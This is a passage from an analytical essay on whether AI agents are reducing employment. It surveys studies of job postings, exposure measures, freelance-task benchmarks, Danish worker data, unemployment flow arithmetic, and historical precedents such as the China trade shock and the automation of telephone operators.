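Most of the evidence on hiring concerns technical staff, who are too few for their job losses to cause mass unemployment. Amodei and Shumer expect agents to do to accountants, clerks and lawyers what they are starting to do to programmers.

### Why software might be a special case

Coding suits AI unusually well. Agents can check their own changes by running tests, and AI companies can train models on huge numbers of practice tasks scored the same way. The work is stored in files that an agent can open, whereas much of what a loan officer needs to know comes from phone calls and meetings that nobody writes down. Few rules restrict coding. AI may therefore reach other occupations later and change them less.

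In March 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how far AI had already spread. Its measure, observed exposure, approximates the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks people already do with Claude. A task counts only if a language model could in theory make it twice as fast and if it appears often enough in records of work-related use. Tasks Claude does largely alone get full weight, and tasks it helps a person do get half weight.

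Computer programmers were the most exposed, with 75 per cent of their work covered. Customer service representatives came second, and data entry clerks, at 67 per cent, were also in the top ten. Thirty per cent of workers had no measurable exposure, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics.

Actual use was far below what seemed possible. By the theoretical ratings, AI could speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 90 per cent in office and administrative jobs. Claude covered only 33 per cent of the computer and mathematical tasks. The ratings also count authorizing drug refills as a task AI could speed up, but Anthropic's economists never saw Claude do it. Legal limits and the need for human checks probably explain that better than the task's difficulty.

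Guy Berger, an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job data, gave a similar ranking in an article by S&P Global (2025). He thought AI's biggest effect on entry-level jobs was probably in software, but that companies in many industries were also automating customer service and administrative tasks. He said it was unclear how much this mattered in aggregate.

Jobs outside software could still suffer more once AI reaches them if, as Bessen warns, demand for the work responds less to price. A phone company's customers, for example, have roughly the same number of billing questions however cheaply it can answer them. If AI doubles output per worker, pay is the only cost and customers receive the whole saving, Bessen's formula gives 41 per cent more jobs in an occupation with an elasticity of demand of 1.5, and 43 per cent fewer in one with an elasticity of 0.2. Steady employment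 among developers is therefore weak evidence that call-centre jobs are safe.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on many kinds of paid computer work, including product design, architecture and video animation. Its 240 real projects, worth $144,000 in total, came from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent passes a project if human evaluators judge its result at least as good as a paid professional's.

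When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the rate at 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

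These results support the claim that coding was a leading indicator of what AI can do. In October 2023, no system could resolve more than about 2 per cent of SWE-bench's coding problems, so by these two tests other computer work was about two years behind coding. This is only a rough estimate, because the tests differ greatly in difficulty.

Freelancers' income could fall suddenly. Without automatic tests, a client has to check every result herself. Suppose she has ten projects that freelancers would do for $600 each, the average in the index. She tries an agent first, which costs $50 a project, and spends $60 worth of her time checking each result. She then hires freelancers for the projects on which the agent failed. At July's pass rate she would spend about $6,150, more than the $6,000 she would pay freelancers to do everything. At November's rate she would spend about $4,600, and freelancers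 would lose 41 per cent of their income from her.

Freelance projects are a favourable case for agents because each one ends in a single product that someone can judge. An office job also involves answering colleagues, remembering past decisions and noticing things nobody asked about.

### Job postings at companies exposed to agents

The first economy-wide study of how agents affect hiring is the November 2026 paper by Borri and colleagues. They followed 1,784 listed American companies, which advertised 34.8 million jobs between January 2022 and July 2026, about 18 per cent of all the postings Lightcast collected.

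The study had no record of which companies used agents, so it inferred each company's exposure from its share price. It estimated how each company's weekly share returns over the previous 26 weeks moved with growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter, after allowing for the movement of the whole stock market. A company has positive exposure if its shares tend to beat the market in weeks when agent use grows unusually fast. Health companies had the most negative exposure on average. Their shares tended to return about half a per cent less in a week when growth in agent use was one standard deviation higher.

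The results compare companies whose exposure differs by one standard deviation. If exposure follows a bell curve, that is the difference between a company with average exposure and one more exposed than 84 per cent of the others.

The measure is meant to capture what investors collectively know about which companies agents will help, including differences between companies that employ the same kinds of people. Borri and colleagues checked it against companies' annual and quarterly reports. In a typical six-month period, 5.5 per cent of companies mentioned AI agents, and the share was 1.4 percentage points higher among companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher.

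But a company's share price can rise with agent use for reasons unrelated to staff, such as selling equipment to data centres. With only 26 weekly observations, unrelated events can also distort the estimate. The September 2025 estimates include data from that spring, when tariff announcements moved the shares of many manufacturers and retailers. The measure also treats falling shares as a sign of low exposure, so a software seller whose shares fall because agents threaten its product counts as one of the least exposed companies, even if agents are about to put it out of business.

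Growth in job postings was 2.11 per cent lower over the next six months, and 3.20 per cent lower over nine, at companies whose exposure to AI agents was one standard deviation higher. These estimates control for industry, month and company characteristics such as size and profitability. Borri and colleagues measured exposure to AI use in general in a similar way, and it did not predict fewer postings once they included exposure to agents.

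A second test used the release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025. Borri and colleagues fixed each company's exposure at its level three days before the release and compared later postings with those from July to September. Growth in postings was 4.73 per cent lower over six months at companies one standard deviation more exposed, and 4.33 per cent lower over nine. Before the release, exposure made no detectable difference to postings. Afterwards, postings were weaker at the more exposed companies in every month up to June 2026, though the gap was clearly larger than chance would explain only from the fourth month on.

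With exposure to general AI also held constant, the six-month figure is 4.15 per cent, or about 82 fewer postings out of 2,006 for an average company in the sample. In a simpler comparison, postings at the least exposed quarter of companies had risen by about 7 per cent after nine months, while postings at the most exposed quarter had fallen by about 1 per cent. Most of that gap comes from companies that expanded recruitment, and much less from companies that cut it.

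The table shows which jobs account for the slowdown. Each figure is the difference in job-posting growth for a company one standard deviation more exposed, holding general AI exposure constant, over the six months after the release.

| Type of posting | Postings of this type | Comparison postings at the same companies |
|---|---|---|
| Senior job titles | −0.4% | −4.5% |
| At least six years' experience | +1.5% | −4.9% |
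| Junior job titles | −5.0% | −3.7% |
| At most one year's experience | −3.3% | −3.5% |
| Candidates expected to use AI tools | −0.2% | −5.2% |
| Occupations most exposed by Eloundou and colleagues' ratings | −3.4% | −4.6% |
| Occupations most exposed by Anthropic's measure | −4.2% | −2.2% |

The effect fell on non-senior jobs. Postings with senior titles, and those that asked for at least six years' experience, showed no detectable change. Junior postings did not do significantly worse, in the statistical sense, than the rest of a company's postings. The slowdown therefore reached mid-career workers too, whereas the Stanford payroll study found losses mainly among workers aged 22 to 25.

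The estimates are negative in all five industry groups but vary widely. Over six months, growth in postings was 4.05 per cent lower at the more exposed health companies and 2.16 per cent lower at the more exposed consumer goods and retail companies. The gap in health widened to 6.71 per cent after the release of Claude Code 2.0. The estimates for manufacturing and energy, and for the remaining mixed group, were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

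In high technology and telecommunications, the estimates were close to zero. This fits poorly with the idea that effects spread outwards from software, because those industries adopted coding agents early. But the measure may have missed an effect, because it compares the winners and losers from agents and would show no difference if both cut hiring.

Another difficulty is that the slowdown wasn't concentrated in work that AI can do. After the release, postings for sales and office jobs grew by 2.7 per cent less at the more exposed companies. Postings for production and transport jobs, much of which is physical work that language models can't do, grew by 2.8 per cent less. Occupations with high scores on the usual measures of AI exposure did no worse than others.

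Borri and colleagues take this to mean that the effect is widespread. It could also mean that the more exposed companies were limiting all hiring for reasons that investors liked. That wouldn't explain why the gap opened only after the release, unless something else changed at the same time.

The study gives some evidence against one rival explanation, that companies cut recruitment to pay for AI. Companies with high exposure to AI in general increased their capital spending by about 9 per cent more, but exposure to agents had no separate effect on that spending. So the companies that spent more on buildings and equipment weren't the ones that advertised fewer jobs. However, this measure misses computing rented from a cloud provider, which companies don't record as capital spending.

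Advertised pay didn't fall at the more exposed companies and may have risen slightly. The study can't show whether anyone lost a job or whether unlisted companies hired the people whom listed ones didn't. Because every estimate compares one company with another, a slowdown or rise in hiring that affected all companies equally would not appear in the results.

### Denmark

Unlike Borri and colleagues, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) had a direct record of who uses AI. With Denmark's statistics office, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from eleven occupations that AI could affect early, including accounting, teaching, journalism, customer support and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and used difference-in-differences to compare people who had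 taken up chatbots with people who hadn't.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the eleven occupations studied, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for people who said they saved a lot of time.

Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff, including early-career staff, at the same rates as those that didn't. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but the workplaces that adopted chatbots did not cause the decline. This seriously challenges the view that AI explains the American pattern, because the American studies of young workers across many occupations had no data on which employers used AI.

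The challenge isn't decisive. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41 per cent of workers had used them, so the comparison was partly between heavier and lighter users. An employer that hasn't adopted AI might also stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to improve. Technical hiring did fall at the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study that bought Copilot, which is a more specialized tool than the general chatbots that Danish employers mostly encouraged.

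Chatbots had no measured effect on hours partly because people filled the time they saved. About 85 per cent of Danish users said they spent it on other tasks. Chatbots also created work, including for some people who didn't use them. About 17 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, and about 8 per cent where employers didn't. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks consisted of checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly. One in ten teachers who hadn't used a chatbot reported extra work, mostly because of how their students were using AI.

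Chatbot users were also more likely than others to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few moved to raise the average.

Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so labour law is unlikely to have hidden an effect. The more important limit is that the records end in December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code. Humlum and Vestergaard's results are strong evidence about the effects of early chatbots but very weak evidence about the effects of agents.

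### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Anthropic's economists used observed exposure to look directly for effects on unemployment. They used the government's household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of American workers with the 30 per cent who had no exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the most exposed group had risen very slightly relative to the unexposed group, by an amount indistinguishable from zero.

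The test could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point, so a collapse in employment would have been obvious. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would go from 3 to 43 per cent, and the national rate from 4 to 13 per cent. The test should also have detected a recession confined to office workers that doubled their unemployment from 3 to 6 per cent. But a quarter of the labour force is more than 42 million people, so about 400,000 exposed workers could have lost their jobs and still been looking for work without the test clearly detecting it.

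Unemployment among workers aged 22 to 25 was flat in the exposed occupations, but the average rate at which people that age started new jobs in those occupations was 14 per cent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. That result was only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 showed no such drop. The study came out in March 2026, so it covers at most the first few months in which agents were common.

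*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) likewise reports little or no effect on unemployment in exposed occupations, along with higher earnings. But it also cites work by Dominski and Lee that links rising exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Dominski and Lee use exposure scores that change over time, and such a basic disagreement suggests that some results still depend on the choice of score.

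Tucker's Census Bureau study, *You're (not) Hired*, compares industries state by state. It finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. A drop that early is hard to attribute to AI alone, because few employers can have reorganized their work around a chatbot within its first few months.

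Official research in France and Canada is also mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to press coverage in November. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must have contributed.

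### The national figures

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026. It had been about 4.6 per cent a year earlier, according to Arizona State University. The rate fell while agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about an eighth to more than three quarters. But hiring was weak, and employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls in November than in October.

The national unemployment rate can miss small changes, since it takes about 170,000 more unemployed people to raise it by a tenth of a percentage point. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, suggests that AI could be creating pockets of disruption too small to see in aggregate data, particularly among young office workers.

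The largest estimate of such hidden losses comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) explains that the researchers extended the growth in white-collar jobs between 2005 and 2019 to the present. On that trend, the United States would now have about 33.4 million of these jobs, 1.5 million more than the 31.9 million it has. The researchers write that the missing workers weren't laid off but are "not being hired in the first place."

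The number of white-collar jobs has also fallen, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. We would expect to see this early on if Amodei's forecast is right, but we would also expect it after a hiring boom. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release and almost two years before coding agents arrived, so AI can't explain why it began when it did. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may account for part of the gap.

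The size of the gap depends on the chosen trend, because the estimate assumes that office work would have kept growing at its earlier pace for another seven years, through a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates. The count also covers only about a fifth of American jobs, while broad definitions of white-collar work include roughly three-fifths, so it could miss losses and gains elsewhere in office work.

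The report's evidence on entry-level jobs is more closely tied to AI, and the change is smaller. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 per cent of an industry's postings, a drop of that size would leave them at 18.4 to 19.4 per cent. In the economy as a whole, the entry-level share barely changed.

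Most of the people who would have held the 1.5 million missing jobs must be working elsewhere, studying or out of the labour force. If they were all unemployed, in addition to those the survey already counts, the unemployment rate would be 4.9 per cent instead of 4.0.

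## How quickly labour markets absorb displaced workers

Even the largest estimate of missing office jobs would leave American unemployment below 5 per cent. Forecasts of mass unemployment therefore depend on much larger job losses to come, and on how long displaced workers would take to find other work. Optimists point out that displaced workers have found new jobs after every earlier wave of automation. Amodei thinks AI is arriving too fast, and in too many occupations at once, for that to happen again.

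### Unemployment as a balance of two flows

Economists often treat the unemployment rate as the result of two flows. Each month, a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs and a share *f* of unemployed people find one. If the unemployment rate is *u*, then *s*(1 − *u*) of the labour force becomes unemployed and *fu* goes back to work. The rate stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at *u* = *s*/(*s* + *f*).

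| Workers losing jobs each month | Unemployed finding jobs each month | Unemployment rate | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 35% | 4.1% | 2.9 months |
| 2% | 35% | 5.4% | 2.9 months |
| 1.5% | 20% | 7.0% | 5 months |
| 2% | 20% | 9.1% | 5 months |

Unemployment more than doubles between the first row and the last, mostly because hiring weakens. Weaker hiring alone raises the rate to 7.0 per cent, while the extra job losses alone raise it to only 5.4 per cent. With the flows in the last row, unemployment gets about 95 per cent of the way to its new level within a year.

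American employers laid off or discharged about 1.6 million people in September 2026, or 1 per cent of everyone employed, and about 6.8 million people were unemployed that autumn. If layoffs were the only way into unemployment, about 24 per cent of unemployed people would have to find work each month to keep the unemployment rate at 4.0 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because some laid-off people go straight to another job, and other people become unemployed by resigning or by starting to look for their first job.

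On these figures, unemployment could reach 10 per cent with no rise in layoffs if the share of unemployed people finding work each month fell from 24 to 9 per cent. The average search would then last eleven months instead of four. If that share stayed at 24 per cent, layoffs would have to rise to 2.7 times their present rate for unemployment to reach 10 per cent.

Losing 9.9 million jobs to AI over five years would raise unemployment only to 4.4 per cent if people kept finding work at today's rate. If the share of unemployed people finding work each month also halved, to 12 per cent, unemployment would reach 8.4 per cent, and the extra layoffs would account for less than one percentage point of that.

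Job searches take longer when more people compete for the same openings, though. Employers had 7.5 million openings in September, about 1.1 for each unemployed person. If 5 million more people were looking and openings stayed the same, there would be about 0.6 for each. This is why the speed of job losses matters so much in Amodei's forecast.

The American economy regularly copes with far more job loss than anyone has attributed to AI. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimates that layoffs averaged 7 per cent of jobs a quarter between 1990 and 2011, or about 9 million a quarter at 2011 employment levels. By comparison, Goldman counted about 5,000 layoffs a month that employers attributed to AI. Many of the layoffs in the paper's estimate, perhaps most, caused little hardship. The estimate also corrects for weaknesses in the government's layoff survey,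 so it isn't directly comparable with today's layoff rate of 1 per cent a month.

SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* reports, as Anthropic's economists did, that unemployment has risen no faster among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed. Recent graduates are doing worse, with their unemployment rate reaching 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. We would expect this when employers keep their staff but hire fewer people, whatever the reason.

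### How fast an occupation can shrink without dismissals

If 10 per cent of workers leave an occupation each year and employers replace nobody, 90 per cent remain after one year and 81 per cent after two. The occupation halves in about six and a half years (0.9^t = 0.5).

| Share leaving each year | Years to halve | Jobs lost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 23% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 41% |
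| 15% | 4.3 | 56% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 67% |

Programmers leave their occupation slowly. The official projections imply that about 4.5 per cent change occupation or leave the labour force each year, so a complete hiring freeze would take 15 years to halve the occupation. A single firm can shrink faster because some of its staff also leave for rivals, where they still work as programmers. If every employer freezes hiring at once, programmers cannot move to rivals, so fewer of them resign. Departures have already become rarer in the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied.

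Employers are also far from freezing hiring completely. Raymond and Dillon estimated a 29 per cent drop in hiring for Copilot. If hiring fell by that much across an occupation that loses 10 per cent of its workers a year, the occupation would be about 12 per cent smaller after five years and would eventually settle at 71 per cent of its original size.

About 13 per cent of an occupation's workers would have to leave each year for attrition alone to halve it within five years. For it to halve in one year, half would have to leave. The faster forecasts therefore require large numbers of dismissals, which American data don't yet show.

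Amodei's best-known forecast, however, is about entry-level jobs, which attrition can eliminate much sooner because people leave them through promotion as well as resignation. If people normally spend five years as juniors and employers stop hiring beginners, then even without dismissals, half of the junior jobs are gone in two and a half years and all of them in five.

A freeze on hiring beginners still wouldn't produce mass unemployment by itself. If 2 million graduates a year looked for office work and half of them found no job of any kind for a year, about a million would be unemployed at any time, adding 0.6 percentage points to the national rate. The rate would reach 10 per cent only if employers also dismissed experienced staff or graduates stayed unemployed for many years.

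Raymond and Dillon cite research finding that earlier automation displaced existing workers in the Netherlands, while in Germany industrial robots mainly hurt young people entering the labour market. They think the response to Copilot looks more like the German case.

### What mass layoffs cost the people dismissed

If employers do dismiss workers, research on earlier mass layoffs is the best guide to the consequences. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed people in Pennsylvania who left an employer between 1980 and 1986 after working there for at least six years. They compared those whose employers had cut staff by more than 30 per cent with similar workers who kept their jobs.

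In one study, workers displaced in a mass layoff still earned 25 per cent less six years later than they would have without it, and their earnings had hardly recovered since the third year. The study left out anyone who went a whole calendar year without earnings. The loss therefore came mostly from lower pay in new jobs rather than unemployment, and the average loss among all displaced workers was probably larger.

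Displaced manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20 per cent less than expected, while those who left manufacturing earned 38 per cent less. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that long-term losses would have been only 30 per cent smaller if the economy in all of Pennsylvania had been as strong as in the Philadelphia area.

Davis and von Wachter measured how these losses vary with unemployment, using American social security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or younger who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after at least three years at an employer with 50 or more staff. They added up each man's lost earnings over 20 years and discounted later losses by 5 per cent a year.

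| Unemployment rate when the job was lost | Loss in years of previous pay | Share of expected earnings over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

A man earning $100,000 would lose the equivalent of $106,000 if his employer laid him off when unemployment was below 5 per cent, and $282,000 if it was 8 per cent or more. If AI pushed unemployment that high, it would therefore displace more workers and harm each of them more. Women's losses were slightly smaller relative to their pay, but they too were much larger in recessions.

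The first row may be too optimistic for someone displaced today, even though unemployment, at 4.0 per cent, is low enough to fall in it. Many of the low-unemployment years in the study came during the boom of the late 1990s, when employers were hiring eagerly, whereas hiring is weak now.

The dismissed workers bore these costs even as national unemployment fell from nearly 10 per cent in 1982 to about 5.5 per cent in 1988. In the flow model, an engineer is absorbed as soon as she takes any job, even at half her old pay. Even the most realistic model of this kind that Davis and von Wachter tested predicted less than a quarter of the actual earnings losses. Unemployment can therefore come back down, as the optimists expect, while many displaced workers remain much poorer for the rest of their careers.

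### The China trade shock

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to rich countries then grew very quickly. Many economists had expected trade with low-wage countries to have only modest effects, because workers would move to other industries and regions. Autor, Dorn and Hanson wrote in *The China shock* that the result "challenged much of the received empirical wisdom".

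The latest study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), follows American workers and local labour markets up to 2019. It links workers to their employers and compares markets that made many of the goods China began to export with markets that made few. The more exposed markets lost manufacturing jobs throughout the period. Jobs outside manufacturing grew, and after 2010 they more than made up for the loss.

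Most of the displaced workers didn't get those new jobs. Former manufacturing workers who moved into other sectors accounted for only 14 per cent of the fall in manufacturing employment, according to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025), a summary of the same study. Workers in exposed places also became less likely to move away, and fewer people arrived from elsewhere in the country.

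The recovery came mainly from young adults who had been below working age in 2001, and from immigrants taking their first American jobs. Many of the jobs were in healthcare, education, shops and hospitality, and 62 per cent of the net growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. In 2019 the share of people in work was still lower than it would have been without the shock, because many former factory workers had stopped working altogether. Because such people don't count as unemployed, a shock like this could do great harm without producing mass unemployment.

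Total employment in the exposed places took about a decade to recover, largely because a new generation of workers replaced the old one. The study compares places with one another, so we can't tell from it how many jobs the whole country lost or gained. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that displaced workers simply move to wherever there is work.

AI may do less local damage than the China shock did. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes in a 2026 review that the office and administrative jobs most exposed to AI aren't especially concentrated in particular places. A dismissed clerk would be less likely to live in a town where the main employer had closed and the shops were losing customers. But the China shock barely affected most office work and many regions. A shock that reached office workers everywhere would leave them fewer healthy places and occupations to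 move to.

### What happened to telephone operators

Telephone operation is the closest precedent for the rapid automation of a common entry-level office job. Operators, nearly all of them young women, connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced them with dial telephones and mechanical switches across more than half of the American network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studied the change using census records.

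AT&T converted to dial telephones one city at a time, and the timing was partly due to chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't until 1939. The study tracks cities before and after they converted and compares them with similar cities that hadn't yet converted.

The number of young telephone operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost immediately. This eliminated about 2 per cent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly recruited from. Because operators often stayed only briefly, the loss of these jobs may have removed a possible first job for 10 to 15 per cent of that generation.

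The women who were already telephone operators were hurt most. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than operators in cities that hadn't automated. Among operators of all ages who were working, automation pushed roughly one in ten into a lower-paid occupation. A government survey in the early 1930s found that of 78 displaced operators, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later, 33 had jobs elsewhere, and the other 27 had no job.

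Younger women who would have become telephone operators found other work, and their employment rate did not detectably fall. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about the same, or restaurant jobs, which paid less. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers create new uses for workers who have become available.

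This is the best historical evidence for the optimists, but it has limits. The estimated effect on young women's employment is close to zero but imprecise, and it only just rules out a fall as large as the number of operator jobs lost. The wage data also cannot rule out a change of 10 per cent either way. Even young women, the group that adjusted best, did worse in cities that depended on manufacturing and in those where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

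The switch to dial telephones also differed in scale, since only a small share of the workforce depended on switchboards and the national conversion took decades. Dial telephones also didn't threaten the jobs that took in the next generation, such as typing and serving meals.

### What slows or speeds adjustment now

Most firms are adopting AI cautiously, which gives workers time to adjust. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20 per cent of American firms use AI and only 5 per cent report any effect on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. Surveys of workers find that over 40 per cent use it. Firms also adapted slowly to personal computers. They invested heavily in them in the 1980s, but the economic returns didn't appear until the late 1990s, after companies had retrained staff and reorganized their work.

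American workers also aren't changing occupations unusually fast. Brookings found that the mix of occupations had changed over three years at about the same pace as after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. It changed faster in the 1910s and in the 1940s and 1950s, when millions left farming. These comparisons are weak evidence about agents, which became common only recently. Agents have spread very quickly since, so cautious adoption may not last.

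New kinds of work can absorb displaced workers. Past research reviewed by Brookings found that new occupations add to employment, particularly when a technology helps workers rather than replacing them. Some Danish workers already have the new task of checking AI's output, but nobody has shown that such work is growing fast enough to employ large numbers of people.

Students are already adjusting. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026 and by 18 per cent over two years, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Graduate enrolment fell by 27 per cent over the same two years. Press reports linked the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so most students who would have studied computing have probably chosen other subjects.

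Because fewer students are enrolling in computing, fewer new programmers will compete for each job in a few years. That will reduce unemployment among graduates only if the subjects students choose instead lead to jobs that AI does not affect. Enrolment also responds slowly to the job market, because students choose a subject based on current conditions and graduate up to four years later. If demand for software recovers in the meantime, the drop in enrolment will make any shortage of experienced engineers worse.

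Enrolment can't help mid-career workers, whose losses come mainly from lower pay in their next job. Ordinary unemployment benefits don't cover this loss because they stop when someone takes a job. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new pay for a limited time. It encourages people to accept a job sooner, which should raise the share of unemployed people finding work each month.

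The United States has run a small wage insurance scheme for workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs because of trade. It paid half of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. A worker who lost a $60,000 job and took another at $45,000 would receive $7,500 in the first year and reach the limit in the second. If she suffered the average losses that Davis and von Wachter found for men, she would lose the equivalent of about $64,000 in a good labour market and $169,000 in a bad one. The scheme would cover about 16 per cent of the smaller loss and 6 per cent of the larger.

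A more generous scheme could cover more, at a higher cost to taxpayers. But wage insurance does nothing for graduates, who have no previous pay to insure, and it can't help anyone find work if employers aren't hiring. It would help much more in a labour market where jobs exist but pay less, like the one displaced factory workers faced after 2001, than in the one Amodei fears.

### If AI can do the new jobs too

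Nobody in 1920 could have listed the industries that would soon hire secretaries for the first time, so our failure to name the jobs of 2035 is weak evidence that there won't be any. But Amodei doesn't deny that new tasks will appear. His reply to this history is that AI will be able to do them too.

Much of the work that absorbed people in the past is still out of AI's reach. Would-be telephone operators mainly went into typing and secretarial work or restaurant work. Typing and secretarial work is now among the most exposed to AI, but restaurant work has almost no measured exposure. After the China shock, new jobs appeared in hospitals, schools, shops and hotels, where much of the work is done in person. This suggests that displaced office workers would be more likely to end up in worse-paid jobs than in no job at all, at least until robots improve.

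How quickly displaced workers find new jobs depends on how fast employers in less exposed occupations can expand. About 49 million Americans work in occupations where Anthropic found no measurable exposure to AI. If 9.9 million displaced workers all had to find jobs there, employment in those occupations would have to grow by a fifth. That is about 0.9 per cent a year over twenty years, but about 3.7 per cent a year over five, roughly three times the growth rate of total payroll employment in the year to March 2024.

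Not everyone would need to take a job in a restaurant or hotel, because hospitals and schools employ many people whose work AI only partly affects. But displaced workers would have less money to spend there, just when restaurants and hotels would need to hire at record speed. Many would also refuse such a large pay cut and keep searching, or stop looking for work, as many factory workers did.
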